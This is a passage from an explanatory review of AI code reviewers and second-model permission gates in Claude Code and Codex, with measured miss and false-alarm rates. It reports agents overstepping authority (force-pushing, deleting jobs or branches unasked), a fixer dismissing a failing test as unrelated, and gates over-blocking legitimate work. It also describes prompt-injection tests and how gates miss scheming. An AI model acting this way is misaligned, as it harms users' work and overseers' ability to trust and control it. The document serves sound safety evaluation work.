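| The plan did not rank accuracy against recall | Chose accuracy and explained this afterwards | Asked the user, who chose accuracy |
| Backup code changed the random seeds | Kept the new method | Restored the seeds, reran the test and kept the new method |
| 8 of 80 extra training samples came from validation data | Adopted the model that scored 90 out of 120 | Kept the baseline, which scored 86 |
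| A connection test used a saved response | Reported that the test had passed | Reported that the live connection was unverified |
| One optimiser had far more tuning than the other | Called it the better optimiser | Kept it but disclosed the unequal tuning |

The reviews brought a problem to the user's attention in all five cases, but they clearly reversed the final choice only in the case of the leaked validation data. In the last two cases the agent responded with a caveat, which had failed the research agents because a caveat can't fix a badly chosen experiment. It was the right response here because the agent's conclusion went further than its evidence.

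Five single comparisons are encouraging but too few to give a reliable success rate. Every task contained a known problem of a kind that the reviews look for, so the comparisons can't show how often the reviews would raise false alarms. Because the triggers, checklists and evidence program were introduced together, it is unclear which helped.

Sun and colleagues measured the evidence program separately, with models acting as outside monitors. One test used 50 real coding sessions in which the agent had made a decision that the user should hear about, and 50 in which it had not:

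| Monitor | Miss rate, raw record | Miss rate, organised evidence | False-alarm rate, raw record | False-alarm rate, organised evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 10% | 6% | 88% | 84% |
| Kimi K3 | 50% | 42% | 40% | 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 46% | 36% | 16% |

The miss rate improved by only two to four sessions per model, but the pattern is fairly consistent. Across this test and two others on code repositories, organised evidence lowered the miss rate in all nine comparisons and the false-alarm rate in eight. GPT-5.6 Luna flagged nearly everything with or without organised evidence, so users would soon learn to ignore it.

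These monitors had not done the work they were judging, so the figures may overstate how well an agent would review itself. Khullar and colleagues found that models judged their own code less accurately in the conversation where they had written it. In another test on 100 real sessions, the three monitors failed to identify or fully explain the important decision in 55 to 59 of them, even though the text they received included the relevant events every time.

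## AI review of AI-written code

Software reviewers have an advantage over reviewers of research papers because they can run the code and see what happens. Programmers also had an established place for review long before AI agents. On GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, a developer proposes a change as a pull request. Colleagues comment on it, the developer revises it, and somebody merges it into the shared code.

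AI tools now often write and review the same pull request. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, identified 2.8 million public pull requests by coding agents, of which 248,641 had at least one AI review. In 84% of those, the same product had written and reviewed the change. In a narrower set of repositories, *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that, among agents' pull requests with any recorded review, 58% had reviews only from AI tools and 8% only from people.

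One product can run several models, so using the same product doesn't always mean using the same model. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb also had no list of the real bugs in the code, so their counts can't show whether reviewers miss the same bugs as the AI that wrote the code.

### Why OpenAI's reviewer runs the code

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes a code reviewer that OpenAI trained as part of two of its Codex models. OpenAI runs it on every internal pull request, and by October 2025 it was also handling more than 100,000 external pull requests a day.

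Most earlier AI reviewers read only the diff (the lines that a change adds or removes), sometimes with a little of the surrounding code. This is fast, but many bugs depend on code that isn't in the diff. Suppose an agent changes a function to return a duration in seconds instead of minutes. The diff looks fine, but a billing program elsewhere in the repository still expects minutes. A reviewer can discover that only by searching for other uses of the function or running the billing tests.

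When Trębacz and colleagues gave GPT-5 the whole repository and let it run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Telling a reviewer to be stricter usually catches more problems but raises more false alarms. The improvement in both suggests that the reviewer had been guessing about things it could now check. Training the model specifically for review improved the results further.

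Access to the repository may not be enough to make a reviewer accurate. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) describes a system that evolves coding agents and their reviewers together. Its later reviewers read the repository before deciding, but all except the last still accepted nearly every patch. The last reviewer accepted 19% of failing patches, compared with 85% for its predecessors on the same patches. However, it also rejected 53% of working patches, up from 11%, a false-alarm rate that few developers would tolerate.

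### What a comment is worth

OpenAI chose to let its reviewer miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues want each comment to be worth the reader's time, and they express its value as:

value = P(correct) × C(saved) − C(verification) − P(incorrect) × C(false alarm)

C(saved) is the loss that a correct comment prevents. C(verification) is the effort of checking any comment, right or wrong, and C(false alarm) is the further harm from a wrong one. As a hypothetical example, suppose that checking a comment takes 5 minutes and that the wasted work and lost trust from a false alarm are equivalent to another 20.

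| Comment | Chance it is correct | Minutes saved if correct | Value in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable crash | 80% | 120 | 96 − 5 − 4 = 87 |
| Doubtful crash | 20% | 120 | 24 − 5 − 16 = 3 |
| Doubtful minor bug | 20% | 60 | 12 − 5 − 16 = −9 |
| Typo in a private note | 100% | 2 | 2 − 5 − 0 = −3 |

A comment is worth posting if its chance of being correct is higher than (C(verification) + C(false alarm)) / (C(saved) + C(false alarm)). With these numbers, the threshold is 18% for the crash and 31% for the minor bug. The comment about the typo is not worth posting, even though it is certainly correct.

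Under the formula, the reviewer should mention a possible bug that would do enough harm, even if the warning is probably wrong. OpenAI prefers precision because it believes false alarms do a lot of harm, since developers stop using a noisy reviewer and it then catches nothing. Trębacz and colleagues call their balance an opinionated guess and let teams adjust it. But for the automated checks used in training code-writing models, they accept many false alarms to catch more mistakes.

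The balance could also change when another agent reads the comments. An agent can check a doubtful comment with little effort, which is a reason to post more of them. But an agent that acts on a wrong comment without checking it can damage working code.

### One model as author and reviewer

OpenAI's code writer and code reviewer are the same underlying model with different tasks, so they might well have the same blind spots. Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests that Codex wrote entirely by itself, so it doesn't simply approve them all. Developers change the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. The reviewer finds a larger share of known bugs in human-written code than in Codex's code, and its performance drops more steeply on Codex's code when it has less room to reason.

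We can learn little about shared errors from the first two figures, because they cover only the comments the reviewer made, and a bug in a shared blind spot would get no comment. The 36% would be informative only if we knew how many of the pull requests had bugs. The gap between 46% and 53% could come from worse comments on Codex's code, or from people caring less about code they didn't write. Authors often use Codex to respond to comments, so the same model may also influence whether a comment leads to a change.

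The test with known bugs comes closer, but its bugs came from comments by an earlier OpenAI reviewer that people had confirmed, so it leaves out any kind of bug that both generations of reviewer overlook. The bugs left in Codex's code may also be harder for anyone to find, since the model may already have removed the easy ones.

A reviewer from another company would help separate these explanations. Suppose OpenAI's reviewer finds 60% of the bugs in human code and 50% of those in Codex's code. If the other reviewer gets the same scores, Codex's bugs are probably just harder to find. If it finds 60% of both, the gap comes from something about pairing Codex with itself. Trębacz and colleagues did not run this comparison, and they acknowledge that they have no clean measurement. They conclude that the reviewer is still similarly effective on Codex's code. That is a reasonable report on its usefulness,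 but it doesn't rule out shared errors.

### Swapping the writer and the reviewer

In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared models' reviews of their own code with their reviews of another model's code on 116 programming-contest problems. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote a solution to every problem, then each reviewed both sets of drafts. The reviewer was given the problem and the draft but could not run any code. It had to return a complete program, either the original or a corrected version, which hidden tests then scored.

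| Writer | Reviewer | Passed before review | Passed after review | Failing drafts fixed | Working drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |

GPT-5.5 fixed nearly two thirds of its own failures. Claude fixed somewhat more of them, but Claude was also the better programmer and could have solved many of the problems from scratch. The two reviewers did equally well on Claude's own failures, but there were only ten, too few to reveal anything but a very large difference. A difference in ability explains these results at least as well as shared blind spots do.

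The last row shows a different danger. If a share *b* of drafts are bad, and the reviewer fixes a share *f* of the bad drafts and breaks a share *g* of the good ones, then:

change in pass rate = *b* × *f* − (1 − *b*) × *g*

For GPT-5.5 reviewing Claude, this is 0.086 × 0.30 − 0.914 × 0.123, or a loss of 8.6 percentage points. With the same rates of fixing and breaking drafts, the reviewer would have added about 9 points if half of the drafts had been bad. As writers improve, more drafts are already good, so a reviewer that rewrites code needs to break a smaller share of them to avoid doing net harm.

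In one case, GPT-5.5 replaced a working method for finding medians with one that failed. Xiang and colleagues suggest asking the reviewer to decide first whether to intervene. A reviewer that can run tests would have less reason to rewrite working code, so the study's results may understate what current tools can do.

### Other comparisons of same-model review

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) used reviewers that list faults instead of rewriting the work. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 10 pieces of code and 20 tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. Claude in a fresh session and three models from other companies then looked for the errors.

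The best outside reviewer, GPT-5.4, did not differ significantly from Claude overall. On the code, Claude scored 40.7 on F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that combines precision and recall. GPT-5.4 scored 29.8 with the same prompt and 37.2 when it could also read the original request. On the tutorials, GPT-5.4 scored about 41 and Claude scored 24.5. Song did not test whether the differences within each category were statistically significant.

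The benefit of a different model was clearer when two reviews were combined. One Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two Claude reviews. But two GPT-5.4 reviews did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so part of the benefit may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. The mixed pair also tended to miss the same errors. Both reviewers missed 65 of the 150 errors, compared with about 54 if their misses had been independent.

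Song's experiment is limited as a test of blind spots because, according to the run logs, Claude planted the errors on purpose, and these aren't necessarily the errors it makes without noticing. The automatic scoring may also have penalised Claude, because it compared review comments with Korean descriptions of the errors and many of Claude's reviews were in English.

*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) is less favourable to mixed teams of models. Adding a second model's findings to those of Claude Haiku 4.5 lowered the combined F1 score, because the models mostly found the same bugs and the second model added false alarms. In 19 of 150 code samples, none of the five models found anything. Developers who care mainly about catching bugs might still accept the extra false alarms.

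There is also direct evidence that models can recognise their own mistakes. In *Broken by Default* (2026), models were asked to check their own code for security problems. A theorem prover had shown all 89 pieces of code to be vulnerable to attack, and the models flagged 70 of them, missing 21%. Because the models were asked about security and none of the code was safe, the test can't show how often they would have flagged safe code. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey, 2026) found little or no self-preference when four models considered revisions to their own drafts in a test on following instructions, though the test could have missed an effect smaller than about 13 percentage points.

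A fresh session of the same model is a useful code reviewer. A different model of similar or greater ability probably adds some coverage, but a weaker one can easily make things worse.

### Imbue's implementer, reviewer and fixer

In most real systems, the reviewer comments and something else changes the code. *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (April 2026), by the AI company Imbue, examines that last step. Imbue asked one agent to fix a bug, a second to review the patch, and a third to address the review comments. Each worked in its own sandbox without seeing the others' conversations. The tasks came from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of real programming problems with hidden tests.

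The average score did not change significantly. In more than 70% of trials, the score didn't change at all, although the third agent, the fixer, often improved the code in ways the tests didn't measure. Scores did rise on some tasks. For example, a change to Ansible, a tool for managing servers, passed 22 of 23 tests before review, and all four versions of the fixer raised that to 23.

Imbue then chose 15 patches that already passed every test, so any change in score had to be damage. The reviewer commented on eight of them. Six of those comments asked for more tests, and two concerned errors or possible edge cases. After the fixer responded, one of the 15 patches no longer passed. With so few patches, the true rate of damage could be well under 1% or as high as 30%.

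In one regression that Imbue describes, Claude Opus had correctly repaired the way a web browser reads colours, and the reviewer sensibly asked only for additional tests. The fixer, a weaker Claude Sonnet model, added the tests but also rewrote the rounding, which introduced a bug. When the fixer ran the test suite, one test failed because of the bug, but the fixer decided that the failure was unrelated to its changes and finished the job.

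More detailed comments made this kind of overreach worse. Imbue gave the fixers either full reviews, with more than 6,000 characters of explanation, or summaries of under 1,000, and counted the lines of code that each fixer changed in 64 trials:

| Fixer | Review | Average lines changed | Most lines changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | Full | 11 | 58 |
| Opus | Summary | 9 | 52 |
| Sonnet | Full | 46 | 343 |
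| Sonnet | Summary | 19 | 160 |

On one task, Sonnet received a summary of three faults and fixed them all with a four-line patch that passed 16 of 17 tests. When it received the full explanation of the same faults, it changed 113 lines across eight files, and the patch passed only 8 of the tests. Imbue thinks the extra analysis gave Sonnet enough material to invent its own approach, which it got wrong.

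Imbue first told the fixer to "Fix the issues identified." When Imbue allowed it to skip anything it wasn't confident about, the worst regressions disappeared, whatever the exact wording. Opus behaved much the same with or without this permission. With the permission, review breaks a smaller share of good drafts, but it could also repair a smaller share of bad ones. Imbue does not report how many real faults the more cautious fixers left alone. Its answer is to have people look at whatever the fixer skips.

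### Anthropic's team of reviewers

Anthropic's code review service tries to remove bad comments before anybody acts on them. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* introduced the service, which sends several agents to examine each pull request, in March 2026. According to Anthropic's documentation, *Code Review*, each agent looks for a different class of problem and can read the rest of the codebase. A separate step then checks each suspected bug against how the code behaves. The service removes duplicates, ranks the remaining bugs by severity and posts them as comments. A review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25 on average.

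The service can start a review when someone opens or updates a pull request, so the working agent doesn't have to request the review or choose what the service reads. A person can also request a review with a comment. The service reports its findings without blocking the merge, but a team can write its own rule to block it.

At Anthropic, the share of pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company adopted the system. The reviewers found problems in 84% of pull requests that changed more than 1,000 lines, and in 31% of those that changed fewer than 50. Engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect. In one case, the reviewers flagged a one-line change that would have broken a live service's login system, and the engineer later said they wouldn't have caught it themselves.

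These figures are better evidence of the volume of comments than of their accuracy. Engineers who ignore a wrong comment don't mark it as incorrect, so the real share of wrong findings is probably higher than 1%. Anthropic gives no miss rate and no comparison with a reviewer from another company, even though Claude writes much of the code.

The team that makes Claude Code has since built more checks around the service. Osmani, Lunt and Wang (2026) write in *How the Claude Code team does code review* that Claude produces about 90% of the product's code. Before a pull request exists, Claude runs the tests and a second agent reviews the diff in a fresh context. The pull request then goes through required tests, Code Review and a separate security review, and unresolved findings from either review block the merge. A classifier decides whether the change needs approval from two people, one person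 or nobody.

Between June and September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, and the share that the team later had to undo fell by more than 40%. The drop is encouraging because it measures what happened to the code instead of counting comments. But the figures don't separate the effect of AI review from that of the other checks, and they include only mistakes that somebody noticed. If merges had exactly doubled and the share undone had fallen by exactly 40%, the total number undone would still have risen by 20%.

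In March, Anthropic said that people still decided whether to approve a pull request. By late November it had launched Claude Ship, which *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck* (Smith, 2026) presents as an attempt to shorten the queue of changes waiting for review. Its agents can review, fix and approve pull requests under a team's policies, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Claude Ship* (2026). If Claude also wrote the change, one family of models can take it from first draft to approval, and blind spots those models share do more harm.

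### Reviewing during the work or after it

Imbue recommends adding a review step inside the agent's loop, so the agent can correct small mistakes before building on them. This is plausible, but Imbue's experiment didn't test it, because the reviewer saw the patch only after the first agent had finished.

The best evidence for reviewing early comes from Rubber Duck, a feature of GitHub's coding agent, Copilot CLI. The working agent can consult a model from another family after drafting a plan, writing complicated code or writing tests. On SWE-bench Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with GPT-5.4 as its critic closed 74.7% of the gap between Sonnet and the stronger Claude Opus 4.6. On hard problems involving at least three files, the critic improved Sonnet's score by 3.8%. In one case, the critic found that a planned scheduler would start and immediately exit without running any jobs, a flaw that is much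 easier to fix in a plan than in finished code.

GitHub attributes the benefit to the critic's different training, but it does not report testing a second Claude model as the critic. A fresh Claude session might have provided much of the same benefit.

The design also gives the working agent considerable control over the review. According to GitHub's *About the rubber duck agent*, the agent usually decides when to consult the critic, passes it the plan or code, and decides what to do with the response. The critic can read the codebase itself, so it doesn't depend entirely on the agent's account. But it can't object to a change that the agent considered too simple to need a second opinion, which is the kind of change that contained Anthropic's login bug.

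Repeated review in the same conversation has its own problems. In Song's experiment, a second round of self-review in the original session was the only arrangement that scored significantly worse than a fresh session. Khullar and colleagues found that models rating their own code in the same conversation mainly overrated patches that failed, which a reviewer most needs to reject. More rounds can also add work on problems the change didn't cause. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) mentions a pull request at Anthropic that went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, and a reviewer that spent most of its effort on existing code.

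If a check comes later, the agent may already have built a lot on a mistake. But a later check covers the code people will actually use, including whatever the agent changed in response to earlier reviews. The Claude Code team therefore runs a fresh-context review before the pull request and separate checks afterwards. Nobody has published a test that removes one stage at a time, so it's unclear how much each contributes.

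Imbue's colour bug shows why the later check matters even after a good early review. The bug entered the code after the reviewer read the patch, and the fixer dismissed the test that revealed it. The Claude Code team reruns its required tests just before a merge, and a failed test blocks the change even if the agent has decided the failure is unrelated.

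## A second model at the permission gate

If a code reviewer misses a bug, the team can usually undo the change later. Some of an agent's other mistakes are permanent, such as publishing a password or deleting the only copy of a colleague's work. A permission gate has to catch these before the action runs.

Claude Code and Codex used to leave such decisions to the user, who had to click "approve" again and again. Many users stopped paying attention, and some turned the checks off. Anthropic and OpenAI then each offered a second model to make these decisions instead, in auto mode for Claude Code in March 2026 and Auto-review for Codex that April. Both are in-loop reviewers, but they differ in which actions they check and how much of the agent's account they read.

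### One command's route through auto mode

Anthropic lists the attempt to "clean up old branches" by deleting them from a shared server among the actions that auto mode should block. The delete command would go through these steps:

1. Claude Code compares the command with a list of tools that cannot change anything, such as file reading and text search, and with any rules the user has set. Reading a file would pass here, but the delete command matches nothing on the list.
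2. Claude Code checks whether the action is an edit to a file inside the project folder. Those edits pass without review, because the user can inspect them later through version control. Deleting branches on a server is a different kind of action, so it goes to the classifier.
3. The classifier, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch, gives a one-word answer on whether to block the command. Its instructions tell it to err on the side of blocking. Most commands pass at this point, but it would probably flag this one.
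4. The same model receives the same input again with a new final instruction, which asks it to reason carefully. It compares the command with more than twenty rules about what to block, then with a short list of exceptions, and then with what the user asked for.
5. The refusal goes back to the agent with a reason and an instruction to look for a safer path without working around the block.

The agent might then show the user the list of branches and ask which ones to delete. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in one session, auto mode pauses and a person has to decide.

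The fast filter saves compute because the model reasons only about the commands that the filter flags. Claude Code also suspends any user rule that would approve almost every command, because the classifier would otherwise never receive the commands that can do the most damage.

Anthropic names four reasons an agent might do something dangerous. The agent might be overeager and go further than the user wanted, misjudge what an action will affect, follow hostile instructions in something it has read, or pursue a goal of its own. The gate can block the action without identifying its cause. But Anthropic tuned the classifier mainly for overeager behaviour and honest mistakes, because it had real examples of both.

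### Why the classifier doesn't read the agent's explanations

Claude Code gives the classifier only the user's messages and the agent's commands, so that neither the agent's justifications nor hostile instructions in a file or web page can sway it. Before the agent reads the results of a command, a separate program scans them and adds a warning to anything suspicious.

Anthropic also tried adding the agent's messages and the results of its commands, but the classifier then did worse on a set of real overeager actions. Anthropic suggests that a shorter transcript is easier to read and leaves less room for the agent's framing to influence the verdict. The test can't show which effect was larger, because it added both kinds of text at once. Adding the same amount of neutral text instead would have shown how much of the drop came from length alone. Setia and colleagues isolated the effect of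 framing in their small test, where a statement that an action was authorised made a transcript judge miss more harms.

When Anthropic also removed the user's messages, leaving only the commands, the classifier missed fewer dangerous actions than with any other input, but it blocked actions the user had clearly asked for. A command to delete a database looks equally dangerous whether or not the user requested it, so a reviewer that can't see the user's messages can be safe only by blocking a lot of legitimate work.

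Some of the agent's framing can still reach the classifier after the agent's prose is removed. Claude Code can hand part of a job to a subagent, a second agent that takes its instructions from the first. In the subagent's transcript, those instructions take the place of the user's messages. If the main agent has misread the user and tells the subagent to delete the remote branches, the deletion looks authorised. Anthropic therefore runs the classifier when the main agent hands over the task, while the user's actual request is still available for comparison. The classifier runs again when the subagent finishes, but by then it can only attach a warning to the results.

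### Error rates in March 2026

Anthropic tested the gate on three sets of actions. The first was 10,000 real tool calls by its employees' agents, used to measure false alarms. The second was 52 real overeager actions that an employee had refused or somebody had flagged afterwards. The third was 1,000 invented attempts to send private data to outsiders.

| | False alarms, real tool calls | Misses, real overeager actions | Misses, invented data leaks |
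|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 17% miss rate, which Anthropic calls "the honest number", is imprecise. It corresponds to about 9 of the 52 actions, and with so few, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The 52 actions also include only those that somebody noticed, so nobody can tell from them whether the gate does better or worse on mistakes that went unnoticed.

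The reasoning stage accounts for most of the misses. The fast filter let through 6.6% of the overeager actions, so the other 10 percentage points or so were actions it had flagged and the reasoning stage then cleared. But the reasoning stage also removed about 95% of the false alarms.

Anthropic doesn't say how many of the 10,000 calls were file reads and project edits, which never reach the classifier. If many were, the false-alarm rate among the commands it did judge was higher than 0.4%.

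Miss rates also depend heavily on the kind of request. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li et al., 2026), an independent stress test on deliberately ambiguous requests, found a far higher miss rate than Anthropic did and attributed the difference to the workload.

A gate that stops five out of six dangerous actions is a large improvement for users who had been running Claude Code with no checks. Anthropic accepts that the gate is arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviews every action carefully, and advises against relying on it for high-stakes infrastructure.

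### When the classifier misjudges consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified that a command would delete something or change shared infrastructure, but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it.

For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the agent then tries to force-push, which overwrites a branch's history on the server and can destroy other people's work. The classifier accepts the request as permission because it is related to the command, although the user never mentioned overwriting anything. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated that as approval for the next one.

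The classifier can make this mistake without reading the agent's reasoning. It has the same vague request as the agent and can interpret it just as generously. This may be why the reasoning stage clears so many dangerous actions, since a model that looks for evidence of permission has more chances to find something that resembles it. Anthropic tried to fix the problem by rewording the classifier's instructions, but every change did more harm than good.

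Anthropic's documentation now has fairly strict rules on consent. The user has to name both the action and whatever makes it dangerous, such as the branch that the agent will overwrite. A request to "clean up the repo" therefore does not authorise a force-push, but "force-push this branch" does. An approval normally covers one action. The classifier should refuse some actions even if the user asks for them, such as sending private data outside the organisation.

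Users can also state limits. If someone writes "wait until I review before deploying", the classifier should block any deployment until that person lifts the limit, even if the agent decides that the review has happened. But the classifier rereads these limits from the conversation at each check, so a limit can disappear when Claude Code shortens a long conversation to save space. Anthropic therefore recommends a fixed rule for anything that must never run.

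Clear limits also help the working agent. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave Claude Code pairs of tasks that differed only in whether the prompt spelled out what the user had authorised. The agent went beyond its instructions in about one in six runs without that statement and in none with it.

### If one action in a thousand is dangerous

The share of the gate's refusals that are correct depends on how often agents attempt something dangerous, as well as on the gate's error rates. Qu and colleagues found that Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, running without a gate, overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs. The tasks were built to tempt the agent, and the figures are shares of whole runs, not of individual actions. They are therefore a poor guide to ordinary work, and any worked example has to assume a rate.

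Suppose that one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and that Anthropic's March error rates apply. In 100,000 actions, 100 are dangerous and 99,900 are acceptable:

| | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions blocked | 93 | 83 |
| Dangerous actions allowed | 7 | 17 |
| Acceptable actions blocked | 8,492 | 400 |
| Share of refusals that are correct | 1.1% | 17% |

Even with both stages, about five refusals in six are false alarms. If only one action in 10,000 is dangerous, the share of refusals that are correct falls to 2%. If one in 100 is dangerous, it rises to 68%. Users may therefore be right that most refusals are mistaken, even though the gate still stops 83 dangerous actions.

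In this example, an approval is much more reliable than a refusal, since only about one approved action in 5,900 is dangerous. Most of that reliability comes from the low base rate, because 999 actions in 1,000 would be fine even without the gate. The gate reduces the number of dangerous actions that get through from 100 to 17, or to between 9 and 30 given the uncertainty in the miss rate.

The reasoning stage removes roughly 8,100 false alarms but lets through about 10 more dangerous actions, or about one for every 800 false alarms removed. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how disruptive a false alarm is. Anthropic says that a false alarm usually leads to one retry, because the agent finds another way. A careful user might well accept 800 retries to avoid losing a production database.

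But false alarms also count towards the limit of 20 refusals, at which point a person has to step in. A session would reach that limit after about 235 acceptable actions on average with the fast filter alone, and after about 5,000 with both stages. An agent meant to work overnight could hardly use the fast filter by itself.

### More context after Apollo Research's tests

When auto mode launched, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warned that the classifier might allow risky actions if it had too little context about the user's environment. Later tests by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, led Anthropic to give the classifier more information.

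Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the tests. Over two weeks, Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic some that the classifier had missed. Anthropic then changed the classifier, and Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks it had not shared. On these unshared attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across the shared and unshared attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

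The result on unseen attacks is more informative, because Anthropic could have fixed the shared attacks individually. A 12% miss rate would fall to about 8% if the classifier caught half of the old misses and lost 2% of the old catches, so the improvement seems to have carried over fairly well. However, Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for the new version, and a classifier that refused more often would also have missed fewer attacks.

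The main change was to give the classifier facts about the code repository, including whether it is public or private. Claude Code also now runs a status check before a command that could discard unsaved work, and Anthropic shows the classifier whether there is any. Because the software gathers this information itself, the classifier gets some facts that don't depend on the agent's description. The check would be little help with the branch deletion, because it covers unsaved changes in the user's own copy, not work that colleagues have stored in branches on the server.

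The classifier also reads the project's standing instructions, and its default model is now Claude Sonnet 5. These changes make the March figures somewhat out of date, but the later figures measure different things:

- In a study with paid testers, Anthropic replaced one ordinary approval request per session with a clearly dangerous command. Auto mode blocked 937 of 1,053 such commands (89%), while the testers caught 13.6%.
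- Among auto mode sessions from May and June that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 2.4% contained serious harm, such as deleting production data, that the user hadn't explicitly requested.

The 89% implies a miss rate of 11%, but this is hard to compare with the 17% because the testers' commands were obviously dangerous. Nothing suggests that anyone had partly requested them, so they hardly tested the classifier's judgment about consent. The 2.4% is a share of suspicious sessions, graded by a model, and can't be converted into a miss rate. The 52 real overeager actions are still the most relevant test for ordinary mistakes, and Anthropic's August article doesn't include a repeat of that test.

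### Codex Auto-review

OpenAI's gate depends on a sandbox. By default, Codex can read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run commands on the user's machine, but it has no network access. It needs permission for anything else. With Auto-review, a separate Codex agent decides on these requests. At launch, this agent used GPT-5.4 with a low level of reasoning.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use:

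| Outcome | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Reviewed and approved | 713 |
| Denied, and the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Denied, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

Auto-review interrupted somebody for only three of the 720 requests, all of which would have done so under manual approval. This fits the general estimate by Trębacz and colleagues that Codex stops about 200 times less often with Auto-review.

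To check for false alarms, Trębacz and colleagues took requests that users had approved in March 2026 and found that the reviewer agreed with 99.1% of the approvals. If the users were always right, the false-alarm rate was 0.9% of reviewed requests. But the researchers also say that people approve commands they don't fully understand, so the reviewer may have been right in some of the disagreements. Some of the agreements may likewise be mistakes that the user and the reviewer both made.

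Real sessions contain few dangerous actions, so Trębacz and colleagues measured misses mostly on synthetic ones. The reviewer denied 90.3% of the overeager actions, which involved unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations. It denied 99.3% of the actions that resulted from hostile instructions. That figure falls to 90.2% if it includes data deletion and tampering, though Trębacz and colleagues consider most of the additional misses too minor to block.

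OpenAI's gate missed 9.7% of overeager actions, compared with 17% for Anthropic's, but this doesn't show that OpenAI's gate is better. Anthropic's own gate missed only 5.7% of invented data leaks, so invented cases may be easier to catch. Trębacz and colleagues also don't say how many cases they used, so readers can't calculate the margin of error.

The 10,000 actions provide a rough check on the assumption that one action in 1,000 is dangerous. At that rate, ten would be dangerous, and if all ten needed approval, a reviewer that caught 90% of them would deny about nine. Auto-review denied seven, and some of those were probably false alarms, so dangerous requests may be rarer than one in 1,000 actions at OpenAI. If they are, an even larger share of refusals are mistaken. However, the count leaves out any harmful actions inside the sandbox.

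Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewer never sees such actions. They warn that Auto-review is not designed to protect against scheming, in which a model hides its real aims, because a request from such a model could look harmless. They recommend other monitoring for scheming, including reading the model's reasoning. Their own testers sometimes misled the reviewer, and they don't expect a system of this kind ever to offer guarantees.

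### The evidence each reviewer gets

OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation describes what the feature's reviewer reads. The table compares this with the requests Claude Code sends to its classifier, according to Anthropic.

| | Auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What it reviews | Commands and other actions that no rule has already settled, except edits inside the project | Requests to go beyond the sandbox |
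| User's messages | Yes | Yes |
| Agent's messages to the user | No | Yes |
| Agent's hidden reasoning | No | No |
| Agent's earlier tool calls | Yes, except read-only lookups | The relevant ones |
| Results of those calls | No | The relevant ones |
| Other evidence | Project instructions and some status checks | Occasional read-only checks of its own |

The difference matters in another case from Anthropic's incident log. A user told an agent to "cancel my job" on a shared computing cluster. The agent looked up the running jobs, chose the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Auto mode's classifier would receive the user's words and the command to delete a particular job, but not the list of jobs. It should block the command, because the user never named that job and it might belong to someone else.

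Codex's reviewer could read the list and, if it included the owners' names, let the agent delete the user's own job but refuse to let it delete a colleague's. The reviewer could also run a read-only check to find out who owned a job, although OpenAI says it rarely does this. But it would also read any message from the agent saying it had found the user's job, and might accept that without looking at the list.

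Anthropic's gate is therefore likely to refuse some harmless actions because it lacks evidence, while OpenAI's gate has more chances to repeat the agent's mistake. The shorter transcript did better in Anthropic's test of other inputs, but the test used Anthropic's own classifier and examples. OpenAI's reviewer may be better at using the extra evidence. Trębacz and colleagues report no similar test, so the effect of the agent's messages on their reviewer is unknown.

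Each company tested its own product on examples it chose. The closest thing to a direct comparison is a study that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, which covered only prompt injection (hostile instructions in material that an agent reads). Anthropic reports that none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review.

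These results reflect the working agents more than the gates. With their gates turned off, attacks on the Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so auto mode had almost nothing to prevent. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time without a gate, and Auto-review stopped about two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. A fair comparison of the gates would test both with the same agent. OpenAI has also updated Auto-review since the study.

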